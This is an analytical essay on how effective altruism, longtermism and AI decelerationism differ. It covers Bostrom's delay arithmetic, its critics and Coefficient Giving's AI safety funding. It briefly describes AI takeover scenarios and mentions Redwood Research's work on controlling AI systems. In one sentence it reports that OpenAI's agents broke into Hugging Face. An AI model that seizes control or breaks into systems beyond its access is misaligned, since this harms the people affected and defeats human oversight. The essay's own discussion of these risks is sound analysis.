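# Effective altruism, longtermism and AI decelerationism: where they overlap and where they part

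## Three ideas that are often taken for one

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good, and acts on the answer. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Decelerationism is support for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) arrive later than it otherwise would, for any reason. Some people support all three. Their opponents and much of the press often treat the three as a single camp of "doomers" or "decels". This habit came to matter in the autumn of 2026, when Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name.

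The ideas differ in kind as well as content. Effective altruism is a practice, with organisations, donors and conferences. Longtermism is a claim in moral philosophy. Decelerationism is a policy preference that people can hold without having a philosophy.

### Effective altruism

Many effective altruists start from an argument older than the movement. In 1971, after poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into destitute refugees, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked what people in rich countries owed them. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medicine are bad. It adds the principle that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a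 child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a death.

Most readers agree that a passer-by should save the child drowning in the pond. Singer argued that the same principle applies at any distance, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Nor is the child's claim on one passer-by any weaker because other people are standing around doing nothing. It follows that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that buying new clothes to look well-dressed is wrong when the money could have kept someone alive. The usual definition of effective altruism does not include this demanding duty, so a person who gives away one percent of her income and looks hard for the best use of it counts as taking part.

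Deciding where to give is a separate problem, which eight friends who worked in finance ran into in the 2000s. GiveWell's *Our Story* (2018) describes how charities published little about whether their work succeeded, and private foundations refused to share what they had found. In 2007 two of the friends, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and started GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Its researchers estimate how much good a programme does per dollar, whereas older ratings looked mainly at overheads. According to GiveWell, more than 150,000 donors have since given over $2.6 billion on its recommendations. About $1.4 billion of that went to its current top charities, and the researchers expect that money to save over 340,000 lives, at roughly $4,100 each.

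The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 with Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income* counts 11,207 pledgers. However, *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (2026) reports that staff can see the giving of only about 30% of pledgers and have weak evidence that many of the others are not keeping the pledge. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, when Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, set up a joint parent body and voted to call it the Centre for Effective Altruism.

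Effective altruism has three big causes: global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports the movement, listed them in an explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, in autumn 2026. He called global catastrophic risk "the most controversial one".

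Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the answers of roughly 1,850 people to the 2024 EA Survey, the latest with published results on causes. Around 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and around 70% gave the same rating to global health and poverty, so at least about four in ten must have rated both that highly. Asked how the movement should split its resources, respondents on average gave 36.6% to near-term work on humans, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to near-term work on animals. (With 10% for everything else, the averages add to more than 100% because not everyone answered for every category.) Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged gave more to longtermist causes (38.9%) and less to near-term work on humans (29.6%).

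Ordinary members' donations reflect different priorities from their survey answers. Of the 2025 pledge donations that Giving What We Can reports, 48% went to global health and wellbeing, 14% to reducing catastrophic risks of all kinds and 12% to animal welfare. If the donors who report their giving are typical, describing effective altruism only as a movement about AI leaves out the cause to which pledgers give most.

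### Longtermism and existential risk

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 for a concern that previously had clumsier names. Contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, derive the view from three claims: future people matter morally; unless some catastrophe cuts history short, the vast majority of people who will ever exist will live in the future; and people alive today can predictably influence whether those future people exist and how well their lives go. Philosophers dispute all three claims, especially the last. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) collects work by both critics and supporters, and one of its four groups of questions is about how far anyone can predict or control the far future.

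Longtermism in its plain form, sometimes called weak longtermism, treats the long-run future as one key priority among several, while strong longtermism treats it as *the* key priority. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) stated the strong form exactly in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argued that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. By "the far future" they meant everything from some distant date onwards, say a hundred years from now. Alongside this thesis about value, they defended one about what people ought to do.

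Their case rests on a comparison with bednets against malaria, which they took to save one life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Against this they set what $100 might do for future people, under three guesses at how many there will be. For AI the sum runs as follows. Suppose the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, one as bad as human extinction or worse, is at least 0.1%, and suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Then $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, and $100 lowers it by one part in a trillion. Multiply by the number of future lives at stake and the results, next to their figures for pandemics and asteroids, are these:

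| Expected future lives | AI safety, lives per $100 | Pandemic preparedness | Further asteroid detection | Bednets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 200 million | 300,000 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (no space settlement, no digital minds) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.00003 | 0.025 |

In the most cautious row, AI safety is the only one of the three that still beats bednets, and it does so by a factor of 4,000. This largely explains why AI became a top priority for many longtermists. Neglect also contributed. Greaves and MacAskill noted that in 2020 only one major foundation treated AI safety as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. But the AI figures also have the least evidence behind them. Astronomers can count asteroids, while Greaves and MacAskill conceded that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety.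 The assumption that $1 billion averts 1% of catastrophes is their own estimate. AI safety would still beat bednets in every row if that estimate were a thousand times too high, but the true figure could also be zero.

They had two kinds of catastrophe in mind. In one, an AI far more capable than people seizes control and kills or permanently suppresses them. In the other, an authoritarian government builds such a system first and uses it to conquer the world and keep its ideology in power indefinitely. Both are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. An everlasting dictatorship fits the second part of that definition even if its population is enormous. Some longtermists would also count a world that gives up advanced technology for good.

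The remedies Greaves and MacAskill named were research to make AI systems do what people intend and policy work to encourage cooperation between countries and companies, not delay. Someone who fears the dictatorship scenario above all may even oppose delay because they want a democratic country to develop advanced AI first.

People can fear existential risk without being longtermists. For anyone who thinks AI might kill everybody within twenty years, concern for people alive today is reason enough to worry.

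### The rationalists

Much of the early worry about AI came from the rationalists, rather than from charity evaluators or moral philosophers. The rationalists are an online community that formed around the website LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky. EA Forum's *Rationality community* describes members as sharing an interest in cognitive bias, existential risk and Bayesian epistemology, the practice of holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every intellectual task, could wipe out humanity. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on the problem.

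Effective altruism's focus on AI owes much to the rationalist community, and The Standard describes a heavy overlap in membership and ideas. But rationalists aim to think more accurately, and a person can take part in LessWrong for years without giving any money away.

### Four demands to slow AI

The opposite of decelerationism is accelerationism, which is support for making AI arrive sooner or removing what holds it back. Its best-known online form, effective accelerationism, takes its name from effective altruism as a jab. Many positions lie between decelerationism and accelerationism, and "slowdown" in a headline can refer to at least four separate demands.

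The mildest way to slow AI is through regulation that does so as a side effect. A law might require companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The tests take time, but someone who supports the law without wanting the delay is not a decelerationist. A pause would halt training of the most capable models, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. A ban would prohibit building superintelligence, with no fixed end date. Pacing, a term that came into use in 2026, means slowing AI progress in a coordinated way without stopping it.

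A ban on superintelligence differs from a pause in scope as well as length. During a pause, nobody trains a more powerful model of any sort, whereas a ban would let companies go on training models that fall short of superintelligence, for medicine, translation or any other use. The hard part would be agreeing on where superintelligence begins.

Reports can easily blur together different demands to restrict AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, appeared together at a conference in Washington and called for significant restrictions on AI, but a government could not carry out both of their programmes. According to Texas Public Radio's guide to the factions, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Sanders asked for an immediate pause until scientists establish safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty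 with China. Bannon asked for a slower pace, a national regulator and an end to all Chinese access to American AI technology.

A person can hold any one of the three ideas without the other two, so none of them implies another. Suppose there are three colleagues, Amina, Ben and Carla. Amina gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity, which she chose after comparing costs per life saved. She has no opinion about AI and doubts that anyone can do much for people in the year 3000. Ben gives nothing to charity, but he believes the billions of people still to come matter more than anything else in politics. He wants AI sooner because he expects it to bring them cures and cheap energy. Carla, a translator, wants a ban on superintelligence because she expects to lose her job. She has never thought about the far future or compared two charities.

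The economist Tyler Cowen holds something close to the general form of Ben's view, which is that faster economic and technological progress is among the best ways to improve the long-run future.

In practice, the ideas do cluster. Ballan reports that survey respondents who endorsed longtermism were more likely to prioritize AI risks. However, this is a correlation among people who already belong to one movement, and someone can prioritize AI risks and want more safety research without wanting to delay AI development.

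### Who counts as an effective altruist

Effective altruism has no formal membership, so whether effective altruists are behind a given law, protest or company depends on who counts as one. People use three tests to decide this, usually without saying which.

The simplest way to define effective altruists is as the people who call themselves that, which spares outsiders from guessing at motives. But this definition includes anyone who likes the name, such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who championed the movement before going to prison for fraud. People can also drop the name without changing their beliefs when it becomes a political liability, as it did in 2026.

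Under a second test, a person or project belongs to the movement if they fund its causes or take grants from funders who belong to it, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which began inside GiveWell. Reporters prefer this test because grants are public more often than motives are. But it would be odd to count a nurse who hands out bednets bought on GiveWell's recommendation and may never have heard of effective altruism.

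The remaining test is whether the case for a project rests on an impartial comparison of how much good different uses of the same money or time would do. Singer met this test decades before the movement had a name. Bannon, whose complaints about AI include lost jobs and threats to religious values, does not meet it, even though he wants AI to slow down. This test reveals the most about why someone acts, but it is the hardest to apply because people rarely publish their reasons in full.

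The tests often give different results. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of the movement, but Texas Public Radio reports that others consider him aligned with it. The same guide distinguishes effective altruists, who generally fund AI safety work, from "safetyists", who do the research and call for regulation. It lists Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist, although he is known for research and public warnings, which would make him a safetyist under that distinction. The Standard places him in the neighbouring rationalist movement.

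Less famous people are even harder to classify. For example, a researcher might have a grant from Coefficient Giving to study how to control AI systems, but not call herself an effective altruist. She might have chosen the work because she is frightened for her own children. She belongs to the movement if funding is the test, but not if the test is self-description or reasoning. A newspaper that calls her "EA-linked" is reporting only the source of her salary.

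## Nick Bostrom's arithmetic of delay, from 2003 to 2026

Longtermists who want to slow AI often rely on a seven-page paper about settling other stars, which Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, published in 2003. He addressed it to utilitarians, who hold that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. In 2026 he published a paper on superintelligence that is much more in favour of speed. The arithmetic in the two papers is similar, but the conclusions differ mainly because he counted everyone who might ever live in the first and only people alive today in the second.

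### The price of a second

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of starlight that now goes unused to support people with good lives. Each year before such a civilisation spreads to the stars is therefore a year of those lives lost. Bostrom estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

His main estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He put the number of stars in the supercluster at 10¹³, the computing power available from each star at 10⁴² operations per second, and the computing power needed for a human brain at 10¹⁷. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay forgoes 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that computers can host people, Bostrom also gave a biological estimate of ten billion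 people around an average star, or 10²³ in all.

A century has about 3.2 billion seconds. Dividing Bostrom's estimate of simulated lives lost per century by that number gives roughly 3 × 10²⁸ per second of delay, which he rounded up to 10²⁹, about three times too high. The same division gives 32 trillion biological lives per second, so his "over ten trillion" is true but low. He also mentioned a published estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but considered it too generous because it assumes a civilisation could use all the lost energy.

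Bostrom granted that these figures seem to give utilitarians an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but he rejected that argument. Speeding up technology looks like the best cause in the world on these figures, because bringing the settlement of space forward by one second would add trillions of lives, while a donor to malaria charities pays thousands of dollars for each life saved.

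### Why safety comes first

His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nobody could realistically delay technology by more than years or decades. Such a delay would lose only a small fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He wrote that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The paper omits the calculation, which is short.

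Suppose a good future would last H years and be equally valuable in each of them. Without a delay, humanity reaches that future with probability p, so its expected length is p × H. A delay of T years raises the probability to p + d but leaves only H − T years, because the stars burn out on the same date either way. Delay pays when

(p + d) × (H − T) > p × H, or d > p × T / (H − T).

If T is much smaller than H and p is close to 1, this is roughly **d > T/H**. With H at one billion years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to 0.01 × 1 billion, or 10 million, years. If humanity has only an even chance of survival to begin with, the same cut justifies a delay of nearly 20 million years, so Bostrom is right to say "over".

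The number of lives per second cancels out because it multiplies both sides of the comparison, so the rule is the same whether the supercluster could hold 10²³ people or 10³⁸. A reader who dismisses simulated minds as fantasy can still accept the rule, provided the future is long.

For a delay of one year, the threshold is one in a billion. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so in practice a longtermist who accepts the rule has to ask whether a delay would lower the total risk or raise it. It could do either. During the wait, people remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which a safe superintelligence might help prevent. If those dangers carry a 1% chance of extinction per century, each year of waiting adds a risk of about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the threshold.

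Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, modelled this trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work that people do. In the model, it is best to wait until the yearly proportional growth in the chance of a safe launch falls to the yearly chance that something else destroys civilisation. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

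A delay might also never end, which would itself be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition. A pause with a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming permanent is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. His argument favours a long delay that works, but does not support abandoning superintelligence for ever.

According to the EA Forum's entry on "astronomical waste", people who use the phrase in arguments for longtermism usually mean the value lost through extinction, whereas Bostrom meant the value lost through delay.

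### The same sum for people alive today

In the last part of the 2003 paper, Bostrom considered person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. On these views, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but failing to create future people harms nobody. He first assumed that nobody then alive would live to see the stars settled, so extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. He placed extinction in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, which made preventing it very important but not overwhelmingly so.

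He then argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of living that long below about 1%, because a breakthrough against ageing might come within people's lifetimes. People alive today would then have an enormous personal stake in the technology arriving soon. A person-affecting utilitarian must weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe, whereas someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety. Bostrom made the same point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* summarises it by noting that the person-affecting perspective favours speed.

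About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is around 0.75% of a world population of a little over eight billion. If safe superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by at least about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact threshold is slightly lower, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. At a starting risk of 20%, it is 0.6 points.) A ten-year pause that began with a 10% risk would have to lower that risk by about seven points.

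These numbers depend on the assumptions that superintelligence would stop death immediately for everybody, including people too poor to pay for treatment, and that nobody would find the cures by other means. They also give the death of a 90-year-old the same weight as that of a child. If the technology would prevent only a tenth of the deaths in its first year, the threshold falls below 0.1 points.

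Even so, 0.75 percentage points is about 7.5 million times the longtermist threshold. Someone who expects a one-year pause to cut extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points should support it if future generations count, but oppose it if only people alive today count and AI would have saved them all.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked, from a person-affecting perspective, which launch date would be best for existing people. He left the interests of future generations for later work. He objected to the common comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette. He thought a better comparison was risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it.

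His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If AI medicine added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

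A second model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. One person in 40 dies each year before the launch and one in 1,400 afterwards, and the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes sense for as long as the fall in risk is worth more than the deaths in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, one year's wait cuts the risk by two percentage points. In the same year 2.5% of people die, and four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the wait also costs two points. Gain and loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months. Other combinations give these results:

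| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once | never |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
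| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. A reader who rebuilt the model found the slip, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits appear only when the risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and waiting achieves little if safety hardly improves, since people keep dying in the meantime.

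Bostrom then varied the assumptions. In the basic model, people facing a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year should launch at once. If they value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years, because the distant centuries they could gain count for little. If life after the launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. If extra years of life matter less the more of them a person already has, the best wait is 4.4 years. Even under this last, more cautious assumption, the best choice can be a large gamble. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress a year, people would wait 8.4 years and then launch with a 21% chance that everyone dies.

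His more elaborate models divide the delay into the periods before and after AGI is built. In the first, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess how the real one will behave. In the second, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research, so Bostrom expected a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% or less after that. The best pause between building the system and releasing it is then under four months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and about six years if it starts at 80% or more. In many scenarios, even speeding up the years before AGI is worthwhile, because the more productive period then starts sooner. Bostrom summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

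He also modelled safety tests, which a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. The best plan in this model is to base the launch date on the test results, launching early after a run of passes and holding back after failures. He added that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gave priority to the worst off would move even faster. He did not treat any of this as a policy recommendation, and he listed many ways a real pause could backfire.

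### Objections to the 2026 paper

Bostrom's death rate is too high for the short delays he favours. He turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant yearly rate of 2.5%, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. For a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, his preference for a delay of months comes from this simplification. Replacing 2.5% with 0.75% in his formula raises the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. The right answer is probably a little shorter, since death rates will climb as today's population ages.

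When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, one reader asked why the paper gives no probability that doctors will learn to slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom had modelled that possibility. If death rates fell to the post-launch level as soon as AGI became possible, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. He also described a case in which waiting 50 years might be sensible. But he treated lower death rates during a pause as a variation on the model and never estimated how likely they were. In his reply, he agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace, and noted that progress so far has been slow.

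The objection is serious because most of the harm the model attributes to delay consists of deaths that it assumes only superintelligence can prevent. If weaker AI systems could prevent some of those deaths, a ban on superintelligence alone would do less harm than Bostrom's figures imply.

Other readers objected to the person-affecting premise. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that existing people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one of several ethical theories that each get some weight in an imagined "moral parliament", and thinks it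 useful to work out what each one implies.

The results are also sensitive to small departures from that premise. One reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly progress, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months and could still expect to live another 1,008 years. Every launch date in the table moved at least four years later. Most parents would probably give up some of a thousand-year life to protect their grandchildren, and if so, few people would choose the model's short waits.

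Some critics disagree with Bostrom mainly about how dangerous AI is. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom has greatly influenced his thinking, but he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58 he is older than most of the world's population, so under Bostrom's model he should be more willing than most to take the gamble. But he worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

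### Whether AI successors would count

Bostrom's 2003 argument treats extinction as the loss of all future value. That is plausible for an asteroid, but Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and ethics on the EA Forum, argues that it is much less obvious for AI. AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might go on to build their own civilisation and settle other star systems. If they were conscious and had good lives, a utilitarian would have to count those lives too, because utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have held that moral status depends on the capacity to suffer or to have preferences, not on species.

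Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species and is not strictly utilitarian. His *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* compares several moral perspectives and finds that delaying AI for the sake of alignment is clearly good from only one, the view that preserving humanity matters in itself. Barnett does not share that view. His claim is narrower than some effective accelerationists' enthusiasm for AI successors, since he thinks a takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed. He also accepts that a utilitarian case for delay could be made, for example by showing that AI systems will not be conscious, but says that advocates of delay have rarely made one.

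Barnett favours speed for the benefit of people alive today. In one exchange, he supposed that AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it. Around 680 million people, or 8.3% of humanity, would die during the pause, and the risk would fall by one percentage point. The critic he was debating accepted that a pause would be wrong if future lives counted for nothing and it cut the risk by less than about one percentage point a year. But the critic expected a larger cut and thought future lives counted for something.

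Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a century of bliss, followed by painless extinction and the arrival of conscious aliens. In the second, everyone alive suffers two years of misery and a painful death, and a new population of humans follows. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but this shows little about how much they value humanity's survival, because the first future is also far more pleasant.

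Several replies concern values. Critics say people care about more than the amount of happiness in the universe, and that AI systems would probably not care about the same things. Barnett answers that every generation dies and hands the world to successors with different values. The critics reply that children resemble their parents far more closely than an AI would, because they inherit their parents' genes and culture. A reply to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* adds that people who reflect carefully may arrive at similar preferences, and that very rich people already give much of their money to causes they regard as altruistic. If so, a human future might put more of its resources towards good ends than an AI future would. Barnett argues, however, that AI systems may not be so alien, because developers train them on human writing.

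If an AI-run future would be worth a fraction q of a human-run one, the delay rule's threshold rises from roughly T/H to T / (H × (1 − q)). If the AI future is 99% as good, a one-year delay has to cut the risk of takeover by 0.00001 percentage points instead of 0.0000001, which is still almost nothing. To overturn the longtermist case for delay, Barnett therefore has to show that the AI successors' future can be expected to be at least as good as ours, or very nearly so, and not just that their lives would be valuable.

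Barnett says that nobody has good evidence either way, and that without it there is no more reason to assume the AI future would be worse than better. That is a fair challenge to anyone who treats an AI takeover as equivalent to an asteroid strike. But uncertainty also gives longtermists a reason to wait, because a takeover could not be reversed and a short delay would lose so little of what they value. Researchers might use the delay to learn whether AI systems are conscious, and people could end it if the answer was reassuring.

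### A future that may be short

The philosopher David Thorstad, now at Vanderbilt University, challenges H, the length of the future. In *High risk, low reward*, he argued that the greater the existential risk, the less valuable it is to reduce it, though the reverse may seem natural. Many people who worry about existential risk think the risk is very high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) cites one estimate of 1 in 6 for this century and another of nearly 1 in 5.

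If the risk stays at 1 in 6 in every century, humanity can expect to survive only about five more centuries. If all of this century's risk were removed, humanity would be certain to survive this century and could then expect five more, a gain of one century. At a risk of 1 in 5, the expected future would grow from four centuries to five, so the gain is again one century. A century of life for billions of people is a great deal, but it is far less than the 10 million centuries in a billion-year future.

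In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) identified the related error of confusing the risk over some period with the total risk over all time. Bostrom's percentage point is a reduction in the chance that humanity *ever* fails. Cutting this century's risk by a point reduces that chance by nearly as much only if later centuries are safe. Otherwise a later disaster will probably destroy most of what the first effort saved. Thorstad also faulted the usual calculations for ignoring other dangers and for neglecting how populations grow and shrink.

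Longtermists can answer that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and considers it poorly supported. Matthew Rendall, in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), criticised Thorstad's treatment of the idea that settling space could end the danger. Superintelligence itself might also end it, by protecting humanity from every other threat. Thorstad found in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that arguments for the hypothesis that don't appeal to AI are too weak to support the enormous value longtermists place on reducing risk.

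The assumption that safe superintelligence would end the dangerous period and make later centuries secure restores the prospect of a billion-year future. It also makes waiting riskier, because each year without safe superintelligence is another year of exposure to war and pandemics.

### Which premises favour delay

Each row below shows how much a delay must lower the risk of an AI catastrophe to be worthwhile when one assumption is changed. The assumed starting risk is low in every row.

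| Assumption | Cut in risk needed for a one-year delay | Delay justified by a cut of one point |
|---|---|---|
| The future lasts a billion years and an AI takeover destroys its value | 0.0000001 points | 10 million years |
| As above, but an AI-run future keeps 99% of the value | 0.00001 points | 100,000 years |
| As in the first row, but other dangers pose a 1% risk per century until safe AI ends them | 0.01 points | 100 years |
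| Existential risk stays at 1 in 6 per century for ever | 0.2 points | 5 years |
| Only people alive today count, and safe AI would save them all | 0.75 points | 16 months |

Longtermism favors delay if the future after a safe launch will be long, if a future run by AI systems would be worse than one run by people, and if waiting lowers the total risk instead of exchanging one danger for another. The number of people who might live in that future doesn't affect the choice between speed and safety. Believing that AI is dangerous doesn't affect it either, unless waiting makes AI less dangerous. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% and will still be 30% in twenty years has no reason in this arithmetic to wait.

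Someone concerned for people already born should also favour delay if each year of waiting cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Even a longtermist should oppose delay if she expects it to result in more reckless developers building the technology.

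## Coefficient Giving's grants: which AI safety work belongs to effective altruism

In Bostrom's models, waiting helps only while safety research is making AI less dangerous. Effective altruists have put far more money into that research than into campaigns to delay AI. The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. A good deal of AI safety work now has other backers, and some of it was never connected to effective altruism.

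### What the AI grants pay for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, looks for causes that are important, neglected by other funders and tractable, meaning that money can make a difference. It began funding AI safety in 2015. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He expected mostly good results but saw a risk of global catastrophe through misuse or accident. Alexander Berger, now the chief executive, still held that view in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, where he called profoundly positive outcomes the most likely.

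Tuna also argues for regulation as someone who wants AI to succeed. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, she compares AI to nuclear power, which American regulators all but shut down after early accidents. She thinks more thoughtful rules could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation.

Coefficient Giving spent $46 million on technical research, including work on alignment, in 2024. Berger later judged that pace too slow and blamed difficulty hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Spending more than tripled to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

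A broader total adds security, such as protecting models from theft, and field-building, which largely means training people and helping them into AI safety jobs. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives this total as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If both documents count technical research in the same way, it rose from about 27% of the total in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and security and field-building received the remaining $122 million in 2024 and $194 million in 2025.

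These are commitments, and some cover several years. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their makers, is due more than $70 million over two years. Its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is due $68 million over three years.

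The broader total is not described as including governance and policy, which have their own team. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates $400 million for 2025, which is $49 million higher. It adds up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general, so governance grants may account for some of the difference.

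Individual policy grants can be small. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology for a project on export controls for AI chips. Such controls are meant to slow AI in other countries, so Americans who want American companies to move fast can support them.

Funders make such grants hoping that a little private money can influence how governments spend much more. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* cites a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose report warned about nuclear weapons in a disintegrating Soviet Union. Its authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced the law that put hundreds of millions of dollars into reducing the threat.

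### AI and global health

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejects the idea that effective altruism is the same as AI safety. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he says global health and development has received much more money than AI for many years.

He is right about the past. Forbes India reports that global health has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving. But at Coefficient Giving the gap has closed. In 2024 it directed $87 million to charities that GiveWell recommends, about half of what it committed to AI safety. This understates its health spending, because it also funded other health work, including vaccine research and efforts against lead poisoning. GiveWell announced that Coefficient Giving had first set aside $175 million for its recommendations for 2026. In July Coefficient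 Giving raised the sum to $1 billion, roughly level with AI, but by the end of November it had made only $373.4 million of those grants.

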